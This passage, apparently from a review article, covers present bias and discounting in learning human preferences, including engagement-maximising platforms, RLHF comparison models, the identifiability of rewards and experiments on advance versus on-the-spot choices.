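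A user in the model looks at one item after another. After each item, with probability $q$, her system 2 still has something to gain from continuing. Otherwise it is done for that visit. With probability $p$, however, the item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next one automatically, whether or not system 2 is done. An item is worth $v$ on average to system 2 while it is still interested, and nothing afterwards. Each item also uses time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. If the user visits at all, these assumptions give

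$$\text{average length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{average net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term of the length is the number of items she wants, and the second is the number she looks at after she would rather have left. If $p$ is zero, length and value rise together as $q$ rises, and the platform's assumption is correct. The next table shows what can happen when $p$ is not zero, with $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

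| Version of the platform | q | p | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.84 | 0.50 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| More compulsive still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

An experiment that recorded only the length of visits could not distinguish the second version from the third, although one helps the user and the other removes nearly all the value of her visit. If the platform keeps becoming more compulsive, her visits get longer until $p$ reaches about 0.71, and then she quits. With $p$ at 0.75, a visit would last eight items and be worth −0.5 to her, so her system 2, which foresees this, decides not to visit. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

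The model does not imply that platforms should remove everything that appeals to system 1, since the same item may also be valuable to system 2. Whether maximising engagement does harm depends on the range of content the platform can choose from. If the content that holds people longest is also the content they value most, it does no harm. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose that platforms learn which kind of content they have by combining behavioural models with small amounts of other data. Their model also suggests that how often people come back should be better evidence of value than how long they stay, because system 2 alone decides whether to start a visit. In practice that evidence would be weaker, because many people open an app out of habit.

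Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Those results fit the model, but the model is theoretical and does not measure how much real engagement is unwanted.

### When an exponential curve is good enough

A learner doesn't always need an accurate model of the person. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider an app that encourages someone to do her physiotherapy. She can reach a goal with a reward of 1 or settle for a nearer distraction with a smaller reward. The app can send a reminder that makes her temporarily more patient, so it has to predict when she would otherwise give up. It can fail to send a reminder she needs or send one she doesn't, and Moore and colleagues regard the missed reminder as worse.

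Treating a hyperbolic person as an exponential one makes planning much easier, and they prove that with $\gamma = 1/(1+k)$ the app never misses a reminder she needs. For a hyperbolic discounter, the first step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $1/(1+k)$, and later steps reduce it less steeply. An exponential discounter with this $\gamma$ applies that first reduction at every step, so she is never more patient than the real person.

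Suppose $k = 1$, the distraction is available immediately and the goal is two steps further away. The real person values the goal at 1/3, but the app's estimate is 1/4. If the distraction is worth 0.4, she would choose it, and the app correctly sends a reminder. If it is worth 0.3, she would choose the goal anyway, and the reminder is unnecessary. An older approximation, $\gamma = e^{-k}$, puts the goal at only 0.14. With this estimate, the app still sends every needed reminder, but it also sends unnecessary ones whenever the distraction is worth between 0.14 and 0.33, instead of between 0.25 and 0.33.

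The proof assumes that each action always has the same result, that the person makes no random errors and that she doesn't mind the effort along the way. The app must also assume that a reminder makes her perfectly patient. Moore and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions in simulations with 1,000 small random worlds. When the app had to learn how actions lead from one state to another, the exponential approximation did better than the hyperbolic models, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic models predicted how people valued their options more accurately, but with them the app missed more of the reminders people needed. When the app knew the effects of actions from the start, a hyperbolic model did as well as one with perfect information.

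So the advantage seems to come from caution, not from the shape of the discount curve. In the simulations, the exponential app assumed that every reminder was fully effective, while the hyperbolic app used the true, smaller effect, which favored holding back. A hyperbolic app with the same built-in caution might have done as well.

The same approximation is riskier for inferring what someone wants. If the physiotherapy patient passes up the distraction for the goal, she must value the goal more than three times as much as the distraction. A learner that uses $\gamma = 1/2$ would infer that she values it more than four times as much. No exponential rate can explain the unused gym membership. Moore and colleagues do not model preference reversals or commitment, and they leave open whether a well-chosen exponential rate would be adequate for inverse reinforcement learning.

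### Discounting in learning from comparisons

Since 2017, much of reward learning has relied on people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour instead of on observed actions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which was better. If $\hat r$ is the reward function the learner is trying to fit, their model of the person is

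$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

This is the noisily rational rule again, applied to the sum of the rewards in each clip. The rewards aren't discounted, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues say this in a footnote, and add that it would also be reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the person's discount function. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, so the assumption hardly mattered.

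Discounting could matter over longer periods. Suppose one plan brings a reward of 3 immediately and another brings 4 two steps later. The formula predicts that someone choosing between them for herself will pick the later reward 73 percent of the time. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ picks it 16 percent of the time, so the learner would wrongly infer that the immediate reward is larger. But someone judging a recording of a robot isn't waiting for anything and may have no reason to discount.

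Later work has mostly kept the undiscounted sum. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for these methods, uses it and leaves modelling people's irrationality to future research. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, list many papers that make the same assumption. They propose instead that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret model predicted real people's comparisons better. It can include a discount factor, but only an exponential one.

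When a discount factor does appear, it usually sets how much the machine values future rewards, not how patient the people giving feedback are assumed to be. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses $\gamma = 0.999$ in planning because, with a badly learned reward function, a policy might otherwise avoid ever finishing the task and accumulate an infinite loss. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the machine maximises an exponentially discounted sum of the task's own rewards and a predicted human reward.

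Language model training usually gives a single reward to a whole response and does not discount, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Knox and colleagues point out that when each item in a comparison is a single step, the discount factor drops out of the formula, so no number of comparisons can reveal it.

Present bias can still affect these comparisons, because people may prefer a response for its immediate benefit. Horter and colleagues name hyperbolic discounting among the biases that can distort people's feedback. A student working late on an exercise might rate a complete solution above a hint, then wish before the exam that she had taken the hint. A model with one reward per response cannot represent her impatience separately from her preferences, so it would learn that complete solutions are better.

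## What observed behaviour cannot reveal

People with different wants can behave identically, so a learner may not be able to work out what someone wants, even from unlimited data. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. With a present-biased person, the learner may be unable to separate what she wants from how she plans or how she discounts, or to tell whether she foresees her own lapses. Watching her in new situations can help with discounting and foresight, but it cannot separate wants from planning unless the learner already assumes something about how she plans.

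### Wants and planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all her biases and skill. The learner observes only the policy. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are.

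For the gym member who buys a membership and then goes home, their argument allows at least four explanations.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A benefit of 30, at an effort of 16 | Naively, with hyperbolic discounting |
| To do exactly what she does (a reward of 1 for each of her actions, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the best immediate reward |
| Not to do what she does (−1 for each of her actions, 0 for any other) | She takes the action with the worst immediate reward |
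| Nothing (every reward is 0) | She follows a fixed script |

All four explanations fit her record perfectly. Observing her at other gyms would not rule out the last three, because the learner can extend the script, or the list of rewarded actions, to cover whatever she does there.

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the last three, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the rewards. Given any correct pair, including the true one, a program can run the planner on the rewards to get her policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the last three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the true one. It also takes very little code to reverse the sign of her rewards and have the planner reverse it back, so a learner that relied on simplicity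 would have almost no reason to prefer her true rewards to their exact opposite.

They go further and argue that the true pair is a good deal longer than the contrived ones, because it must record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases has to include details like that. This part is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality. But the learner is in trouble even if the conjecture is false, since a tie between her rewards and their opposite is no use to an assistant. (The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is shortest, but would presumably have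 to know the true pair first.)

Researchers can infer preferences from behaviour if they also make assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. All the learners in earlier sections relied on such assumptions. Evans and colleagues, for example, considered only planners who pursue their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that where the reward is obvious, as for a server who wants to win the game, a researcher can infer the person's beliefs instead.

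People make such assumptions all the time, and often make the same ones, so the theorem is no reason to doubt that the gym member wants to be fit. But part of the reason for believing it has to come from outside the record of her behaviour.

### Wants and discounting

Suppose the learner does know how she plans, namely that she is naive and discounts hyperbolically, with $k = 1$ and a noise level of $\alpha = 1$. Even if the learner also knows how each action leads to the next state, and exactly how often she takes each action in each state, it cannot determine her rewards.

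The same problem arises with exponential discounting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain it by counting. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $nm$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only $n(m-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. For a noisily rational exponential discounter, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping:

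$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns any number at all to each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this is true however rich the data are. It does little harm if the learner only wants to find the best policy in the same environment at the same $\gamma$, because the shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

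Skalse and Abate prove similar results for noisy naive and sophisticated people. For each type, behaviour determines the reward up to a particular kind of potential shaping, which may shift the values of all the actions in a state $s$ by the same amount $\Phi(s)$. The learner has to calculate those values as that type of person would. The new rewards have no simple formula, so the learner works them out backwards from the end of the task.

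In the gym example, we can fix the value of going home at 0. At the gym, the naive person counts the later benefit at half its size, so the learner can reduce the benefit by 2 and the effort by 1 without changing how often she exercises. The learner then adjusts the reward for buying so that the plan is still worth 1 to her at the start. All three reward functions predict that she buys 73 percent of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27 percent of the time.

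| Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Later benefit | Value of exercising without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 14 |
| 0 | −10 | 18 | 8 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An adviser who weighted the present and the future equally would encourage her to exercise if her rewards were those in the first or second row, but not the third. The adviser cannot tell from her behaviour in this environment which case applies.

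Suppose the adviser discounts exponentially at a rate $\gamma$ that differs from the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever her true rewards, some other rewards would produce the same behaviour but have a different best policy by the adviser's standard. This holds in any task that must end, as long as one choice makes some state more likely than another choice does, which is true of nearly all such tasks. Advisers will usually want a different discount function from hers, because an adviser who used hers would copy her lapses too.

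The proof does not cover the case $\gamma = 1/(1+k)$, where the person and the adviser give the same weight to a reward one step away. Moore and colleagues recommended this rate for their reminder app. Skalse and Abate show that the same problem can still occur in some environments. The gym is one of them, because at $\gamma = 1/2$ the first row of the table implies that she should not buy a membership and the third row implies that she should.

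These results assume that the learner knows nothing about the rewards in advance. If it knows from the price list that buying has a reward of −1, only the first row still fits. Knowing the price doesn't help if the person is sophisticated. She expects to go home from the gym, so in Skalse and Abate's model the benefit has no effect on whether she buys. The learner can make any benefit fit her behaviour by choosing a matching effort.

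### A second environment

The theorems also concern a single environment. Suppose a second gym offers a class that takes the same effort and brings the same benefit, but one step later. Exercising there is worth $-16 + 30/3 = -6$ with the rewards in the first row, $-4$ with those in the second and $-1$ with those in the third. The naive person would exercise on 0.2 percent, 1.8 percent or 27 percent of her visits, respectively, so a learner that observed enough visits could identify the right row.

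There are general results of this kind for exponential discounters. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or at two discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition on the two environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter who can put an optimal agent in any environment needs only a few environments. Skalse and Abate have no such theorem for naive and sophisticated people. The gym example suggests that varied environments would often help for them too, if the learner knows the discount function and the rewards are the same in each environment.

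If the discount function is unknown, every new delay adds a new unknown. A learner that observes the class with its benefit immediate, delayed by one step and delayed by two steps has three measurements but four unknowns: the effort, the benefit and the weights at the two delays. Assuming a hyperbolic curve solves the problem, because a single $k$ then gives both weights, but the answer depends on that assumption being correct.

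Simulations show the same difficulty with exponential discounting. In a toy problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), with behaviour from only two people, every pair of discount factors fitted with some reward function, and about 40 percent of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. In most of the paper's tests, however, only the true discount factors could explain the behaviour of several people with the same rewards.

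### Impatience and present bias

Economists have studied the same question for the quasi-hyperbolic weights $\beta$ and $\delta$. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) consider sophisticated people who choose repeatedly, with random shocks to their utility. The learner knows the distribution of the shocks and sets the utility of one option to zero. Abbring and colleagues prove that for any $\beta$ and $\delta$, exactly one set of utilities then fits the choices perfectly.

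The argument works backwards from the last period, when there is no future to consider and the learner can infer the utility of each choice from its odds. In the period before, the odds depend on immediate utility plus $\beta\delta$ times the value of what comes next. The learner can assume any $\beta$ and $\delta$, subtract the second term, and call the remainder utility. It can then do the same for each earlier period.

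To make progress, the learner needs an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that an option gives the same immediate utility in two situations with different future prospects. Abbring and colleagues give the example of a shopper buying margarine. If buying a brand makes her loyal to it, she may care what rival brands might cost later. Today's rival prices help predict later ones, but they do not change how much she enjoys the margarine she buys today. If they affect whether she buys this brand, she must be thinking ahead.

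Two such restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of $\beta$ and $\delta$, but there may be more than one. In a ten-period problem with both restrictions in the first period, there can be at most 81 pairs. In a three-period example, there is only one. The choices in period two reveal the product $\beta\delta$, since that is the weight the person gives to the next period. The choices in period one then separate $\beta$ from $\delta$, because the weights the person gives in period one to periods two and three differ only by a factor of $\delta$.

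In practice it is hard to separate present bias ($\beta$) from long-run discounting ($\delta$). Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.5$, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates were scattered along the curve $\beta\delta = 0.4$, so they were fairly precise for the product but not for $\beta$ or $\delta$ separately. When they fitted an exponential discount factor instead, they got 0.40. A person with that discount factor is very impatient but never changes her mind, whereas the simulated people did change theirs and might have wanted help sticking to their plans.

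Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions are a poor way to capture preference reversals. They recommend looking for more direct evidence of reversals, or for evidence that people are willing to restrict their own options. Their method also assumes that people are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee their own present bias, and it doesn't readily extend to naive people.

### Leaving things to the last day

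If some days are busier than others, even a time-consistent person may put off a task until just before the deadline, hoping for an easier day, so finishing then is not clear evidence of present bias.

Suppose someone has two days to do a compulsory task, and the cost each day is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Without present bias, she does it on the first day if the cost is 1, because the expected cost of waiting is 2. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $\delta = 1$, the expected cost of waiting counts as only $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, so she always puts the task off. But if the cost is 1 or 5, waiting counts as $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, and she does the task on the first day when it costs 1. A learner who sees only that half of such people finish on the first day cannot tell whether they are unbiased and face costs of 1 or 3, or are present-biased and face costs of 1 or 5.

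Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that the day on which someone finishes a task does not reveal whether they are present-biased if the distribution of payoffs is unknown. They assume that the payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution every day, and that the learner knows the exact probability, for each day, that someone who has not yet finished will finish that day. This probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person is present-biased. Conversely, for any sequence of probabilities that never falls, and any $\beta$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some distribution of payoffs would produce that sequence, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

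One example is a parking fine due within thirty days. A time-consistent person and a sophisticated person with $\beta = 0.8$ face slightly different cost distributions of the same standard shape. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are about 73 percent on the last day.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming a particular distribution, but that assumption can determine the estimate. In another example, the person has no present bias ($\beta = 1$) and her payoffs are uniformly distributed over five periods. The learner knows the mean, the variance and $\delta$, but tries four other standard distributions. Its estimates of $\beta$ range from 0.56 to 0.82. The best-fitting model, which assumes a normal distribution and a naive person, gives 0.82 and fits so well that the learner would have little reason to suspect an error. Heidhues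 and Strack find that the estimate of $\beta$ is still well below 1 with 30 or 60 periods of data. In a variation where the person is actually naive with $\beta = 0.9$, adding more periods eventually makes the estimates worse.

It helps if the learner also observes how much people would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. As the deadline approaches, this option loses value faster for someone who is waiting for an easy day than for someone who merely wants to avoid the effort now. Even so, with five periods and a known $\delta$ of 1, any $\beta$ from 0.82 to 1.28 fits the uniform example. With twenty periods, the learner can pin $\beta$ down if it knows $\delta$, but otherwise it cannot rule out a $\beta$ of 0.84.

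Heidhues and Strack point out that present bias may still be a major reason why people finish tasks at the last minute. Their result is about what completion times alone can prove, and they expect other kinds of data to provide better evidence.

### Naive and sophisticated people who act alike

A learner may know someone's utility and discounting and still not know whether she is naive. Suppose she has a cake to eat over three periods, with logarithmic utility, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$. In period one she wants to maximise

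$$\ln c_1 + \tfrac12 \ln c_2 + \tfrac12 \ln c_3.$$

If she is naive, she eats half the cake and plans to eat a quarter in each of the other two periods. But in period two she maximises $\ln c_2 + \tfrac12 \ln c_3$, so she eats two thirds of what is left. Over the three periods she eats 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the cake.

If she is sophisticated, she knows in period one that she will later eat two thirds of whatever she leaves. Leaving an amount $W$ is therefore worth

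$$\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{2W}{3} + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{W}{3} = \ln W + \text{a constant}.$$

The naive person values $W$ at $\ln W$ plus a different constant, and the constant does not affect how much to leave. So the sophisticated person also eats 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. She is less happy about how the rest will be eaten, but cannot improve it by eating more or less now. Changing the size of the cake would not distinguish the two people, because the fractions stay the same.

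Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people with logarithmic utility save the same amounts whatever their discount function. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend his result to the utility function $c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where a higher $\theta$ means a stronger preference for even consumption and $\theta = 1$ stands for the logarithm. They prove that the sophisticated person saves at least as large a share of her wealth as the naive one in every period if and only if $\theta$ is at least 1. With the same $\beta$ and $\delta$ as before, the shares eaten in period one are:

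| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

These gaps are small, and a learner that isn't sure of $\beta$ and $\delta$ could easily misread them. At $\theta = 1/2$, a naive person with $\beta = 0.56$ and $\delta = 0.89$ eats the same amounts in all three periods as the sophisticated person in the table. The product $\beta\delta$ is 1/2 for both.

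Groneck and colleagues show that the result breaks down when people have risky income or cannot borrow. Suppose the cake eater with logarithmic utility will get another 0.3 of a cake in period three and can't eat any of it earlier. The naive person eats 65 percent of the first cake in period one, planning to save a little of it for period three. The sophisticated person knows that she would eat whatever was left in period two, so she saves nothing for period three and eats 67 percent in period one.

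A time-consistent person could also eat the original cake this way. If she enjoys cake three times as much in period one, and twice as much in period two, as she does in period three, she also eats 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This is a preference about dates, like wanting champagne on a birthday, Strotz's example, and she never regrets it.

An offer in period one to fix an equal split of whatever cake is left afterwards would distinguish all three people. The sophisticated person would give up as much as 2.9 percent of the cake for it, because the split she expects without the offer lowers her utility by $\ln(\sqrt{18}/4)$, about 0.059, and losing a fraction $f$ of the cake lowers it by $-2\ln(1-f)$. The naive person would accept the offer if it were free but would give up no cake for it, since she expects to divide the rest equally anyway. The time-consistent person would turn it down even if it were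 free.

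## Comparing advance choices with choices on the spot

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an offer that separates the three cake eaters, which ordinary life may never present. It can ask someone in advance how much work she wants to do on a later day and how much she thinks she will choose when that day comes, then let her choose again on the day. The learner can infer her present bias from the difference between her advance choice and her choice on the day, and use her prediction to infer how much of that bias she foresees.

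### Three answers, two parameters

Suppose that her disutility from doing $e$ tasks is $e^2/2$, that each task pays $w$ some weeks after the work, and that $\delta = 1$. When she chooses in advance, the effort and the pay are both in the future, so $\beta$ discounts them equally. She maximises $\beta(we - e^2/2)$ and chooses $w$ tasks. On the day, the effort is immediate and $\beta$ discounts only the pay, so she maximises $\beta we - e^2/2$ and chooses $\beta w$ tasks. Her prediction of that choice is $\hat\beta w$, where $\hat\beta$ is the bias she expects to have.

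If her answers are 40, 38 and 36 tasks, then $\beta$ is 36/40, or 0.90, and $\hat\beta$ is 38/40, or 0.95. She foresees half of her present bias, because she expects to fall two tasks short of her plan but falls four short.

| Person | Advance choice | Prediction | Choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Naive, β = 0.90 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Partially naive, β = 0.90 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
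| Sophisticated, β = 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 36 |

The estimates of $\beta$ and $\hat\beta$ depend on how quickly the cost of the tasks rises, but not on how unpleasant the tasks are overall. If they were twice as unpleasant, all three answers would halve and their ratios would stay the same. But if the cost grows with $e^{1.6}$ instead of $e^2$, the same three answers imply a $\beta$ of 0.94 and a $\hat\beta$ of 0.97, although she still foresees about half of the bias. The learner can find the exponent by varying the pay. Doubling the pay doubles the number of tasks she chooses if the exponent is 2, and roughly triples it if the exponent is 1.6.

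People have little reason to answer carefully if nothing depends on their answers. Experimenters therefore usually collect several choices for the same day, draw one at random and have the person carry it out.

### Effort and money

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 Berkeley students for a seven-week experiment. The students transcribed blurred rows of meaningless Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1 they divided tasks of each kind between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates, under which each task done in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same divisions again without seeing their earlier answers. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars in week 7, so the choices affected only how much they worked and when.

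The 80 students in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2 but chose 24.1 when the week came, about 9 percent fewer. These students were dividing a load between two dates, not choosing how much to do for pay, so Augenblick and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from how far the division shifted towards the later date. They used the different exchange rates to work out how quickly the burden of effort rose. Their estimate of $\beta$ was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.03.

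The same students also divided sums of money between dates, and here $\beta$ was 0.97. With only the three-week delays, it was 0.99, not significantly different from 1. A student's bias over money barely predicted their bias over effort, with a correlation of −0.05.

Choices about money are a poor measure of impatience because people don't have to spend money when they get it. At the best rate in the experiment, a student could have about 14 dollars now or 20 dollars three weeks later. Even if she badly wants to spend money today, she can put 14 dollars on a credit card, wait for the 20 and keep most of the difference. Her choice is then some evidence of the interest rates available to her, but very weak evidence of her impatience. The students' behaviour fits this explanation, because 86 percent of their money choices put everything on one date, compared with 31 percent of their effort choices.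 A student can't borrow an hour of transcription in the same way, although she could make time for it by putting off other chores, such as laundry.

Someone may also take 50 dollars today over 55 next month because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later or don't want the trouble of collecting the money. Augenblick and colleagues cite several studies in which present bias over money nearly disappeared once researchers made early and late payments equally reliable and convenient. So the choice between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow illustrates a preference reversal well, but a learner that relied on such choices could easily misclassify a present-biased person as time-consistent.

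The estimate for effort may overstate present bias. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, cites a meta-analysis in which Imai, Rutter and Camerer found no present bias over money and a bias-corrected average $\beta$ between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort.

### How much of the bias people foresee

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, added predictions. Over seven weeks, 100 people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and the estimate of $\beta$ was 0.83. (With the squared cost of the example, it would have been about 0.89. The cost of these tasks presumably rose more steeply.)

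Augenblick and Rabin estimated from individual data that people's predictions accounted for only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. With a $\beta$ of 0.83, that corresponds to a $\hat\beta$ of 0.97 or 0.98, which is close to full naivety.

A later experiment found that people were much more aware of their bias. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier method assumes people are equally biased about effort and money, and equally aware of both biases. To avoid this assumption, they ran a three-day online experiment and paid for all the work on the third day, so the pay was immediate for some choices and delayed for others. People chose 4.2 fewer tasks for the same day than for later days, and they had predicted a difference of 3.1. Depending on the estimation method, $\beta$ for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79 and $\hat\beta$ between 0.80 and 0.88. For money, $\beta$ was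 again close to 1.

The assumption about money does not explain the disagreement, because when Cerrone and colleagues applied it to their own data, people appeared more aware of their bias rather than less. It may be easier to predict what one will do tomorrow than some weeks from now. Until someone settles this, a learner has no good default value for $\hat\beta$ and should ask the person.

Asking for predictions has a difficulty of its own. A large reward for accuracy gives people a reason to do whatever they predicted, so the prediction becomes a way of committing themselves. With no reward, they may answer carelessly. Cerrone and colleagues compromised on 20 pence if one randomly drawn prediction turned out to be within two jobs of the actual choice. (A job was a bundle of tasks.)

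### Groceries ordered a week ahead

People who volunteer for seven weeks of transcription may not be typical, and they know they are in a study. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) compared advance and immediate choices among 389 grocery store customers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles who did not know they were in an experiment. The customers signed up for free home delivery and chose from a list of 20 foods a week ahead. The person who delivered the order also brought other foods from the list and offered up to four exchanges without advance notice.

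Every combination that customers could reach by exchanging had been available a week earlier, yet 46 percent of them exchanged at least one item. Their exchanges left them with fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. A noisily rational person would also swap a few items, but random variation should not favour one kind of food over another, and Sadoff and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that chance explained the exchanges. They judged whether customers were aware of their inconsistency by who later agreed to give up the chance to exchange, which the next section discusses.

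### Adding an opportunity that goes unused

A learner can also detect naivety without asking for predictions. In *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, Freeman (2021) compares when a person completes a task with and without an extra opportunity to do it. ("Preproperation" is O'Donoghue and Rabin's word for doing something too soon.) Adding an opportunity that the person doesn't use makes no difference if she is time-consistent, but it can make her finish later if she is naive and earlier if she is sophisticated.

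The earlier report and coupon examples show both effects, with the same four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and $\beta = 1/2$.

| Activity | Weeks available | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1, 3 | Week 1 | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| Report | 1, 2, 3 | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 1 |
| Coupon | 2, 4 | Week 4 | Week 4 | Week 4 |
| Coupon | 2, 3, 4 | Week 4 | Week 3 | Week 2 |

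If she can write the report only in week 1 or week 3, she compares a burden of 3 now with a later burden of 8, which she halves to 4, so she writes it in week 1. If week 2 is added, the naive person plans to write the report then, because that seems less of a burden than writing it now. She puts it off twice, as before, and writes it in week 3. The sophisticated person knows that she would let week 2 pass, so she ignores that option and still writes the report in week 1.

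With the coupon, everyone waits for the last film if the only alternative is the one in week 2. If week 3 is also available, the sophisticated person knows she would give in then, so she goes in week 2. The naive person goes in week 3 because she now can, so we can't infer from her change of date whether she is aware of her present bias.

The method works because fully naive and fully sophisticated people can each shift in only one of these ways. A fully naive person who was already waiting has more reason to wait when she gets another opportunity later, so she never acts earlier unless she takes the new opportunity itself. A fully sophisticated person who will pass up an opportunity knows this beforehand, so that opportunity can't have been her reason for waiting. A partially naive person might shift in either way.

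If adding an opportunity makes a person finish later, the learner has to check that she passed up that opportunity. In the full four-week version of the report example, the sophisticated person writes in week 2, but without week 4 she would write in week 1. Adding week 4 therefore delays her, although she is not naive and never reaches week 4. The learner also needs to observe the same person twice with the same costs, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than to find in a record of everyday behaviour.

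### Other reasons for a change of mind

People may do less than they planned for reasons other than present bias. Someone may find out after planning that the work is harder than she thought, or that she has an exam to study for. If the tasks are harder than she thought, she should want fewer of them next week as well as today. The learner can therefore ask her about both dates at the same time, and only a difference between her answers suggests present bias. Participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment chose less work for the present than for any later date.

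Augenblick and colleagues checked for new information in another way. If the students had discovered that extra work became unpleasant faster or slower than they expected, they should have moved work to week 3 at some exchange rates and to week 2 at others. On average, they moved it to week 3 at every rate. Lack of time doesn't explain the shift either, because the students typically chose about eight hours before the deadline.

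Uncertainty that people foresee can even make present bias look weaker than it is. Suppose the tasks are equally likely to turn out 20 percent easier or 20 percent harder than average. The person in the first example still asks for 40 in advance. With a $\beta$ of 0.90, she then does 45 on an easy day and 30 on a hard one, an average of 37.5, and the learner estimates $\beta$ at 0.94. Augenblick and colleagues found an error in the same direction in most of their simulations.

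These checks do not rule out every explanation based on new information. Strack and Taubinsky, cited by Cerrone and colleagues, show that if the learner knows only which option the person ranked higher on each occasion, different assumptions about what new information she received can explain the same answers. Measuring how strongly she prefers an option, for instance in money, can help the learner tell these explanations apart.

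Tastes can also change with a person's state. Projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's future feelings will match one's present ones, so someone who has just finished a dull task wants less of it on any date. Augenblick and Rabin report signs of this bias, with people wanting 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks after working. In a learner's data, it would appear as a difference between answers given before and after work. Augenblick and colleagues kept it constant by making the students do ten tasks of each kind before every set of choices. The grocery experiment had no such control, and some customers may have been hungrier when the food arrived than when they ordered it.

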